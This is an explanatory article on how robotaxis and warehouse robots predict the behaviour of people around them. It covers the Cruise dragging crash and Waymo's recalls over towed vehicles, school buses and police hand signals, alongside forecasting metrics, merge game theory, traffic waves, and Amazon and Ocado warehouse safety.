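Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision according to what the car had hit, where and how hard. It sometimes kept the car still, but often made it pull over out of traffic. In this case it got the woman's position wrong and so classified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop. The software also failed to identify the woman as a person, but that made no difference at this stage because it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

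The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have taken it, but a map error put the lane's edge in the wrong place. The software therefore rejected the spot, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Then the woman's body resisted the car's motion and a wheel began to slip. The software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

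As at the flooded church car park in Atlanta, pulling over is safe only if the area around and under the car is clear. If dragging someone were 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrived, a car should stay put if there were more than a 0.01% chance that someone was underneath. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving. This seems right, because the car had already stopped and could wait for an answer.

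Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 driving systems and described a software update that would have kept the car still in this crash. The recall addressed only what the car did after a collision and did not address its failure to anticipate one.

### What followed for Cruise

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, citing public safety (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

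Much of the trouble came from how Cruise described the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to the law firm whose investigation Cruise published. Staff planned to show the dragging on video and did not mention it aloud, but connection problems disrupted the video in several meetings. Cruise's written crash report also left it out. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to giving the agency a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

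In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the cost, the time needed to expand and growing competition, so the crash may not have been decisive (GM, 2024). NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision. NHTSA closed the case, noting that the recall had addressed the cars' behaviour after a crash and that Cruise no longer had any cars on the road (*PE23018 Close Resume*, 2025).

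### A pickup truck towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving along the central turning lane, but the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on its right. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Neither robotaxi had passengers, and no one was hurt.

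According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle and did not follow directly behind the vehicle towing it. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo had updated them all by 12 January 2024, a month before it filed the report.

Waymo has not published the mistaken forecast, but geometry suggests how it could have gone wrong. Software normally predicts that a vehicle will travel roughly in the direction it points. It would therefore predict that a pickup angled 15 degrees away from the lane and moving at 25 mph would drift almost 9 metres sideways in three seconds and clear the lane. In fact, the tow truck was keeping the pickup from drifting. The forecast would be even further off if the software treated the direction the pickup's front end faced as its direction of travel.

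A much simpler rule, that a vehicle will keep doing what it has done for the last few seconds, would have worked better here. Cruise had a related problem with vehicles that bend in the middle, such as buses and tractor-trailers. *Ads software error may cause crash*, a notice of its April 2023 recall, describes software that could wrongly predict their movement. These vehicles and tow trucks are common, but each consists of two connected bodies whose movements the software cannot forecast separately.

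### How software forecasts other drivers

A forecasting model typically takes as input a second or more of each road user's recent motion, along with the map and the traffic lights. It outputs several possible paths, each a series of positions over the next few seconds, and gives each a probability. For a car approaching a red light from a side street, it might give 75% to stopping at the line, 20% to stopping and then turning right, and the rest to variations on these.

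To measure the error, researchers compare the forecast with the path the road user actually took. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions. Since a model offers several paths, a common version uses only the best of them:

error = min over k of (1/T) × Σ ‖predicted position of path k at time t − true position at time t‖

Here k numbers the paths and the sum runs over T time steps. Argoverse, a public benchmark, allows six paths and counts a miss if none of them ends within two metres of the true position. Other scores evaluate the probabilities a model assigns. A model that gave probability p to what happened receives a penalty of −ln p, which is 0.3 for an event it gave a probability of 75% and 7.6 for one it gave 0.05%.

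An invented example shows why rare manoeuvres get so little weight. Suppose one driver in 2,000 runs the red light, and leaving that path out adds 20 metres of error each time. Including it would reduce the average error by 1 centimetre. If 5% of drivers make a slower version of the right turn, and a separate path for it reduces the error by 1 metre each time, the average falls by 5 centimetres. A model trained to minimise the average will therefore use its sixth path on the slow turn. Scoring the model's probabilities hardly helps, because cutting the probability of running the light tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.005%, adds 2.3 to the penalty only once in 2,000 cases, or about 0.001 on average.

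Some prediction models can fail to predict wrong-way driving even when the sensors detect the car clearly. These models build their candidate paths from the lanes on the map, each with its legal direction, so no path matches a car coming the wrong way.

A self-driving car should assign a low probability to another car running a red light while that car is far away, but should raise it if the car doesn't slow down. Suppose the probability starts at 0.05%, and the car is still doing 40 mph at 30 metres from the line, where it would have to brake very hard to stop. If 90% of drivers who run the light reach that point at that speed, and only 0.1% of those who stop do, the probability that it will run the light rises to about 31%. A model trained on few such cases may keep predicting that the car will brake late and stop.

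Recorded driving makes this worse because most recordings end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate possible futures of a traffic scene, starting each scene half a second before a real collision. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in only 9% and 12% of their futures. A model designed to correct the bias produced one in 86%, but it also produced collisions in 8% of its futures for similar-looking footage that ended safely. Half a second is too late to prevent most crashes, so the result is mainly evidence of how strongly ordinary models are biased toward safe outcomes. On a second set of footage, which showed routine driving, no model produced collisions in more than 1% of its futures. A rate of 8% in everyday traffic would cause a lot of needless braking.

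Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency when lives depend on a system. Planning software can account for this by considering both how likely each forecast path is and how much harm it could cause, as in the closed-lane example. But if the forecast leaves out a path, the software gives that path no weight, however severe the crash would be.

### Assuming that other drivers stay within limits

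A car can avoid relying on forecasts by assuming only that other drivers stay within reasonable limits, and then keeping enough distance to be safe whatever they do inside them. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, turned this idea into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its minimum following distance is

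d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

where v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it might still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while braking. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

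Suppose both cars are doing 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and the following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared (a) during that time and then brakes at 4 (b), while the car ahead brakes at 8 (B). The following car needs 6.7 + 0.25 + 25.9 = 32.9 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 11.2. The minimum distance between them is about 22 metres, which the following car covers in 1.6 seconds at 30 mph.

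The guarantee fails if the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops within 3 metres instead of 11. The following car would hit it at about 18 mph if it braked at the planned 4 m/s². On a dry road it could brake at 8 m/s² and stop nearly 5 metres short, but on a wet road it could not brake harder than planned. It would need a gap of 33 metres to be safe even if the car ahead stopped instantly. With cars 5 metres long, that gap would cut the number of cars a lane can carry by about 30%, and other drivers would be tempted to move into it.

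No workable distance protects against some traffic violations. An oncoming driver on a two-lane street can cross the centre line at any moment. A robotaxi that always allowed for this could never pass an oncoming car, and stopping would not make it safe. A robotaxi also can't control how closely the driver behind follows. In Denver in August 2026, a human driver who ran into the back of a Waymo yielding to a pedestrian received a citation for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

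Under the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car has right of way only when other drivers give it, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. These rules matter when a driver breaks the assumptions, but they do not guarantee that the car can prevent a crash. In November 2023, a driver fleeing the police in San Francisco ran a red light and hit a Waymo and another car that had entered the junction on green, then struck pedestrians on the pavement, according to The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would correctly clear the Waymo of blame, which is useful in court but does not protect pedestrians.

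### How well robotaxis avoid other drivers' mistakes

The best recent evidence comes from crashes at junctions, where red-light runners cause much of their harm. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, regardless of who was at fault.

In a crash between two cars, one driver usually makes the first mistake, so the average driver is responding to someone else's mistake in about half of their crashes. A robotaxi that never made the first mistake, but responded to other people's no better than a human, would have about half as many crashes. To have the reported 96% fewer, it must also have avoided about 92% of the injury crashes that others would have started. Some of that may come from caution, such as waiting a moment after the light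 turns green, and people may drive differently around robotaxis. The study is also Waymo's own. But these factors would need to have a very large effect to remove the advantage.

Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a sober human driver who always watches the conflict develop. This is a much harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues simulated both in fatal crashes that had happened in Arizona, as the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%, while some were unavoidable for both. The finding that constant attention alone would prevent most of these crashes is more reliable than the gap between the two, because the set of crashes was small and the software is now old.

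A crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 probably belongs in that last group. Two Waymos had stopped at a junction on Van Buren Street when an oncoming car hit one of them at speed. The impact pushed that Waymo into the other one, in the next lane, and it also struck the vehicle behind (The Machine Record, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*). Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). Police said speed may have contributed, but they were still investigating.

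Better forecasting could have done little to help the Waymo that the car hit. At 60 mph, an oncoming car covers 50 metres in 1.9 seconds. If the robotaxi had recognised the danger at that distance, taken half a second to respond and then accelerated briskly from a standstill, it would have moved less than 3 metres, which is less than its own length. It also had one vehicle behind it and another beside it.

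## How human and machine road users misread each other

A robotaxi's software predicts what other drivers will do while those drivers try to predict the robotaxi. This makes mixed traffic, in which people and automated driving systems share the road, harder to predict than each driver would be alone. If a robotaxi starts to merge because its software predicts that a driver will hold back, the driver may hold back only because the robotaxi has started to merge. Two careful road users can also block each other or collide because each mispredicts what the other will do.

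### A merge as a game

Suppose a robotaxi needs to move into a lane where a driver is approaching from slightly behind. Each can go first or yield. The table shows invented penalties for each outcome, with the robotaxi's first and the driver's second.

| | Driver yields | Driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi goes | 0, 2 | 100, 100 |
| Robotaxi yields | 5, 5 | 2, 0 |

A road user who yields while the other goes loses 2 points for the delay. If both yield, they slow down and hesitate, and each loses 5. If both go, each loses 100 for the risk of a collision.

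Let p be the probability that the driver yields. The robotaxi's expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) if it goes and 2 × (1 − p) + 5p if it yields. Going has the lower expected loss when p is above 98/103, or about 95%. The driver faces the same calculation about the robotaxi.

The game has two stable outcomes, in which one road user goes and the other yields, but it does not determine which one goes. People usually decide this with an indicator, a small change of speed or a glance. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each yields at random about 95% of the time. Both then yield in about 90% of encounters, and both go in roughly one in 420.

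Reputation can also determine who goes first. If human drivers learn that robotaxis almost always yield, they will go first. The robotaxis' recordings will then show that drivers rarely yield, and software trained on those recordings will keep yielding. Each side will predict the other correctly, but only because both sides act on their predictions.

The software must also set p to the chance that the driver yields once the robotaxi has signalled and begun to edge over, which might be 97%. Drivers seldom slow down when nobody is merging, so a model that ignores the robotaxi's own move might put p at 10%, and the car would never merge. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built a planner that modelled how a human driver would respond to the car's actions. At a simulated four-way stop, the planner made the car reverse slightly to encourage the other driver to go first, although nobody had programmed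 that manoeuvre.

### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described what they called the freezing robot problem. It occurs when a robot's planner forecasts each person's path separately, as if people did not respond to the robot, and then searches for a path that avoids them all. In a dense crowd the planner finds no such path, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

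Part of the difficulty is that forecasts become vaguer the further ahead they reach, until people might be anywhere in the space. But Trautman and Krause argued that forecasting each person's movements more precisely would not be enough. For example, four people might walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. If each is 50 centimetres wide and walks in the middle of a one-metre strip, the gaps between neighbours are 50 centimetres. A robot that needs 80 centimetres cannot get through if everyone keeps straight on, but it can if the two people in the middle each move 15 centimetres outwards, as most people would.

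Trautman and Krause's solution forecasts everyone together and includes the robot as one more member of the crowd:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … × P(person n's path)

The separate probabilities describe where each person and the robot would go if alone. The factor ψ is close to 1 when the paths stay apart, and falls towards 0 when any two come too close at the same moment. A small step aside hardly lowers the probability of a person's path, but a near-collision makes ψ tiny, so people make room in the most probable set of paths. The robot starts along its own path from that set, and the software recalculates as people move.

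Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested the method in 488 runs in a university cafeteria and published the results in 2015. At densities near 0.8 people per square metre, a version that also modelled where people were heading did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so ignoring cooperation can make a robot more dangerous as well as slower.

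A car can rely less on cooperation than a slow cafeteria robot can. In the merge example, suppose attentive drivers yield 99% of the time, but one driver in ten is looking at a phone and does not yield. The overall chance that a driver yields drops to 89%, below the 95% the robotaxi needs. It should therefore edge over while it can still turn back, and complete the merge only if the driver starts to make room.

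### How assertive a robotaxi should be

Caution becomes expensive quickly as traffic gets heavier. If cars arrive at random, the average wait for a gap of at least τ seconds is

(e^(qτ) − 1)/q − τ

where q is the number of cars that pass per second. With 600 cars an hour, a driver who accepts a 5-second gap waits about 3 seconds on average, and one who insists on 8 seconds waits about 9. With 1,800 cars an hour spread over several lanes, the waits are 17 and 99 seconds. The people queuing behind the more cautious car may then take risks to get round it.

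An assertive car saves time but leaves less margin if the other driver is slow to react. In 2025 Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it needed to do so to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, had also noticed the cars becoming more assertive.

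Other people noticed robotaxis breaking rules. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, and found no driver to ticket. The U-turn may have been an ordinary mistake unrelated to assertiveness, as may a robotaxi's attempt to pass a Highway Patrol car during a traffic break in November 2026. Hogan argued in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that a human driver would have approached the patrol car cautiously and let it lead.

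Waymo's shift makes sense for merges, where waiting also has drawbacks and the other driver can usually respond, but much less sense where the law already sets who must wait and the person at risk may be a child.

### School buses and a misplaced courtesy

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions must usually stop. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. Waymo traced the behaviour to features designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.

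Those features had caused no such problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it. The software treated the bus driver as wanting to go, when the driver wanted everyone to stay still.

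The first case Waymo linked to this fault was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

After the update, the software no longer prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. But the fix works only if the software detects that the signals are active.

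A Waymo in Atlanta may have had trouble recognising a stopped school bus. The car stopped beside the bus, then drove round its front and past the stop arm while students were getting off, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Waymo said that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached. News reports of the case prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

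The Austin school district recorded more cases than Atlanta's. It listed 19 illegal passes in a letter, and in November Tanya Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, wrote to Waymo about it. In one case, a car went past "while the student was still in the road", according to the letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were picking up and dropping off students. Waymo refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

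Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 passes by late January, some of them after the recall. The district's request for a pause was reasonable. School buses load and unload for only a few hours a day, so pausing during those hours would have been a small burden on Waymo while it found out whether the fix worked.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, a wrong answer from remote assistance led a Waymo to pass a school bus that was loading students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the event from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. the bus stopped on an undivided street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other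 way, was the first vehicle to stop for it.

Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo had sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and so did the driver behind the robotaxi. No one was hurt.

As in Koopman's traffic-light example, the car acted on an agent's wrong answer. The human drivers may have made the mistake more likely, because four vehicles passing a bus suggest that its signals are off. The NTSB has not established why the agent gave that answer.

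The car could have given the answer less weight. Suppose it had estimated from its own sensors an 80% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that they were active would still be 0.016/(0.016 + 0.196), or about 7.5%. If passing a loading bus were 50 times as bad as waiting another half-minute, the car should wait whenever that chance is above 2%. Waiting would also have given the car better evidence, because a bus driver folds the arms back before moving off.

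Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News put illegal passes in Austin at a little over 7,000 a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000. Waymo's 23 would be about 0.7% of the roughly 3,500 expected in half a school year at that rate. But Waymo had at most a few hundred cars in a city with hundreds of thousands. Even if each one drove five times as far as a private car, they would probably account for much less than 0.7% of the traffic. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars made more illegal passes per mile than human drivers did, though they may have done more of their driving on streets that school buses use.

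### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). That is nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update.

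The update may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, but almost a year, including about nine months of school, passed between the end of the update and the opening of the query. If the cars had passed 10 buses a month before the update and 3 per school month after it, there would have been 20 incidents before and 27 after. The true figures could show a large improvement or none, but NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

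Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging if true, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The wording also suggests that citations continued for some months after the fix.

The fix may have corrected the software that moved a car to get out of a bus's way, but left other causes in place. It could not help when the car's cameras had no view of the lights, or when an agent gave a wrong answer. NHTSA's query will examine the causes of the later incidents, which are more useful to know than their number.

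### Police directing traffic by hand

Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. The cars could fail to stay stopped for hand signals, and the recall covered as many vehicles as the closed-lane one, Rivers reported. The recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, so the fix has been on the road for only about a month.

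A police officer's order to stop still applies when a truck passes between the officer and the car. A human driver remembers the order, but software that works out the rules mostly from what its sensors detect at that moment can lose it. Suppose the software is 99% sure that an order to stop still applies, and each second it fails to detect an officer 5% of the time when one is there. After one second without detecting the officer, its confidence falls to 83%. If it counts each of the next two seconds as new evidence, its confidence falls to 20% and then to about 1%, and the car moves off.

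The error is treating the three seconds as independent, since the same truck hides the officer throughout. Software that accounts for the truck should keep its confidence near 99%, because it would detect no officer whether or not one was there. Waymo has not said whether its software made this kind of mistake.

Even in full view, a police officer directing traffic is harder to interpret than a traffic light. A light has a fixed place on the map and applies to particular lanes, but an officer can stand anywhere and stop cars from the north with one hand while waving on cars from the east with the other. From 30 metres away, two neighbouring lanes are only about 7 degrees apart, so a self-driving car that slightly misjudges where the officer is pointing can mistake which car the order is for.

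The software must also decide who has authority to direct the car. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a freeway it is not allowed to use. A sensible rule would be to obey almost anyone who signals "stop", since an unnecessary stop usually only causes a delay. The car would need strong evidence of authority before following a signal to break a normal rule, because obeying a false "go" can cause a crash. But this rule would let any bystander hold up a robotaxi by raising a hand.

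People also misread self-driving cars. An officer directing traffic can usually tell from a driver's face or nod that the driver has understood, but a robotaxi has no driver to look at. The officer may turn to the next lane while the robotaxi is still processing the order.

### How people drive around robotaxis

Drivers often hit automated cars from behind. In 2017 Francesca Favarò and colleagues studied 26 crashes of self-driving test cars in California and found that about 60% were rear-end collisions. This is often taken as evidence that automated cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

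A high share of hits from behind can also come from good driving. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance, and in three of them another driver hits them from behind. If a robotaxi has the same three but avoids six of the other seven, it has four crashes. Hits from behind then make up 75% of its crashes instead of 30%, although they are no more frequent. A fair test would compare how often other drivers hit each kind of car from behind per mile on the same streets.

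Unexpected braking is still dangerous. A driver might be following 1.5 seconds behind a robotaxi at 30 mph when it brakes firmly to a stop for a hazard that does not exist. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard, the cars stop almost touching. If the road ahead looks clear and the driver takes half a second longer to believe that the robotaxi is stopping, the driver's car hits it at about 20 mph.

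In 2022, Xiao Wen and colleagues analysed recordings that Waymo had released to researchers. They found that people drove more smoothly behind Waymo's self-driving cars than behind human drivers, and left shorter time gaps. A steady car in front is easier to follow, but the shorter gap leaves less time to react on the rare occasion when that car stops for no visible reason.

People may also take advantage of machines. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play simple cooperation games with partners described as either human or AI. Players expected both kinds of partner to cooperate about equally often, but were more willing to exploit the AI. In a study reported by the same researchers in 2025, participants in the United States again treated the AI worse, while participants in Japan treated the two much alike. The players risked a little money and nobody's safety, so the results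 are weak evidence of how often drivers will cut in front of a robotaxi. But they are a reason to be careful about applying driving habits learned in one country to another.

Some people have obstructed robotaxis on purpose. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In July 2025 the software engineer Riley Walz got about 50 people to order Waymos to a dead-end street there at the same time. Software can learn to recognise a prank, but a car that reliably stops for people will always be easy to block. Penalising people who deliberately block the cars is a better answer than building cars that push past pedestrians.

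### Machines that steady traffic

A machine's predictability can also help the drivers behind it. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track and asked the drivers to keep a steady speed. Although there was no obstacle, a stop-and-go wave soon formed and travelled backwards through the cars. Each driver braked slightly more than the one ahead, so small changes in speed grew as they passed from car to car.

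Raphael Stern and colleagues showed in an experiment published in 2018 that one car could largely remove a stop-and-go wave. They put 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres round in Arizona and let a wave develop before one car changed how it drove. That car held close to the average speed and let the gap ahead grow and shrink instead of closing it at once. In the best run, the variation in speed fell by about 80% and fuel use by about 40%. Hard braking fell from nearly nine times per vehicle per kilometre to almost none. In one run a trained human drove the car this way, so the benefit came more from the way of driving than from the automation.

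A simple calculation shows how one steady car can have so much effect. Suppose each of the 21 human drivers passes on a change of speed 10% larger than the one they received, while the steady car passes on only a tenth of the change it receives. Over one lap, the change is multiplied by 1.1²¹ × 0.1, or about 0.74, so the wave shrinks each lap. On an open freeway, the wave does not return to the same steady car, and it would regain its original size after about 24 human drivers. In this example, about one car in 25 would have to be steady to keep the wave from growing.

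In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers tried this in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It used 100 cars with modified adaptive cruise control, which sets speed and following distance. A person steered each car, while nearly 300 roadside cameras tracked the traffic along about four miles of the route. In 2025, Nathan Lichtlé and colleagues estimated energy savings of roughly 15% to 20% around the controlled cars.

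That estimate is less certain than the ring-road result. The researchers calculated energy use from the vehicles' movements and could not replay the same morning without the 100 cars, and freeway traffic varies from day to day with crashes and weather. When a car leaves a larger gap on a multi-lane freeway, other drivers may also move into it, which was impossible on the ring.

Automation steadies traffic only if engineers design it to. In 2020 George Gunter and colleagues published tests of adaptive cruise control in seven car models on sale to the public. All seven amplified changes in the speed of the car ahead, so a long line of them would have worsened a stop-and-go wave.

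## Robots in warehouses and on sidewalks

A company that owns a warehouse can decide what the floor looks like, who may enter and which route every robot takes, whereas nobody controls everyone on a public road. Amazon runs its warehouses this way and had more than a million robots by mid-2025.

### How Amazon makes a floor predictable

On Amazon's robot floors, low wheeled machines drive under shelving units called pods, lift them and carry them to employees who pick out the goods. According to Amazon, one model, Hercules, finds its position by reading a grid of coded markers on the floor. A robot that measured its travel by counting wheel turns, with an error of 1%, could be a metre off after 100 metres. If it also read a marker every metre and corrected its position each time, the error would stay at about a centimetre.

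Central planning software gives the warehouse robots their overall directions, though each robot makes some decisions about its own movement. The software has a record of where it has sent each robot, while a robotaxi has to estimate where hundreds of strangers will go. For most warehouse moves, the transition probability P(s'|s,a) of the expected result is close to 1, almost as in chess.

Amazon also allows only authorised specialists into the areas where Hercules and a stronger model, Titan, work. The specialists wear vests that robots can detect. Before Amazon introduced the vests, workers marked off the grid squares where they would be, and the traffic software sent robots around them. Built In's *Safety wearable helps robots steer clear of Amazon warehouse workers* quotes Brad Porter, then a vice president at Amazon Robotics, saying that the vest lets robots detect a person from further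 away and change their routes without anyone marking off squares.

The vest replaces a difficult vision problem with a signal that is easy to recognise. It protects only people who wear it, so the robots need other safeguards. Hercules has a forward-facing 3D camera that helps it tell people from pods and other robots.

Stopping is also much safer in a warehouse than on a road. A stopped robot won't block an ambulance or get hit from behind by a truck, and the planning software can send the other robots around it. Amazon can therefore have its robots stop at the slightest doubt.

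### Dropped goods and worn floors

Goods fall off shelves even on a closed floor. An employee quoted by Amazon described using the vest to open a path across the robot floor and fetch a fallen item. Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* describes an "amnesty technician" in Kent, Washington, whose job is to keep the floor clear so the robots can keep moving.

A fallen object can be dangerous in itself. In December 2018, 24 workers at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey went to hospital after a can of bear repellent burst. Local officials said an automated machine had punctured it. A system could have correctly classed the can as a small obstacle without recognising that its contents were hazardous.

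Wear and spills make the floor markers less reliable. Missing one marker is harmless in the example above, since the error only grows to 2 centimetres before the next one. But a spilled liquid can cover several markers and make the wheels slip at the same spot, so the robot loses its corrections where it most needs them. Bad weather similarly impairs several of a car's sensors at once, but a spill is easier to deal with because a warehouse manager can close the aisle and mop it up.

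### The fire at Erith

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided and started a fire at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, run by the online grocer Ocado. Its robots drive on a large grid of rails and lift crates of groceries from the stacks below. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) records that the brigade received the call at 12:42 p.m., sent 15 engines and around 100 firefighters, and had the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning.

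The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse hurt no one and damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Ocado credited fire-control measures, many of which it had added after a safety review in 2019, the year an electrical fault started a fire that destroyed its Andover warehouse. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reported that Erith handled up to 150,000 orders a week. Ocado reopened part of the site within two days but had to cancel thousands of orders.

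Ocado has not published why the robots collided, but the system's design leaves little room for error. Ocado has described robots that travel at up to 4 metres per second and pass within 5 millimetres of each other. At that speed, a robot covers 5 millimetres in about a thousandth of a second, which is far too little time to detect a neighbour in the wrong place and brake. The robots avoid each other by keeping to their planned positions. If one slips or loses contact with the control system, the plan no longer matches its position, and the robots beside it have almost no time to respond.

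Ocado can run its warehouse robots 5 millimetres apart, a gap that would be absurd between cars on a street, because the grid they move on is so predictable. It has used most of that predictability to increase speed and density instead of keeping it as a safety margin, so fire precautions have to limit the damage when robots collide.

### Injuries in robotic warehouses

Workers in robotic warehouses can be injured without a robot touching them. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal analysed internal records from 150 Amazon warehouses and reported that serious injuries were about 50% more common at sites with robots. Reveal attributed the difference to the pace of work. Robots bring shelves to workers who stand in one place, so they walk less but repeat the same reach and lift far more often.

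Amazon disputed Reveal's account and later reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable incidents than its other sites, and 18% fewer incidents that caused lost working time. Neither comparison isolates the effect of robots, because robotic warehouses tend to be newer and handle smaller goods, and the rates also depend on how readily each site records injuries.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran later compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic ones but 77% more minor ones. This fits how robots change the work, since they remove some falls and heavy lifting but add repetition. It also helps explain how Amazon and its critics can both find figures in their favour. With these changes, a warehouse that had five severe and five minor injuries a year would have three severe and about nine minor, so the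 total would rise even though severe injuries fell. Whether that is safer depends partly on how disabling a "minor" strain becomes after a few years.

### Working without the fence

Fences take up space and keep robots from much of the useful work. Until recently, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, worked only behind barriers. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, complained in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a customer can't put each of 150 robots in a 10-by-20-foot plexiglass enclosure. Those enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet (2,800 square metres).

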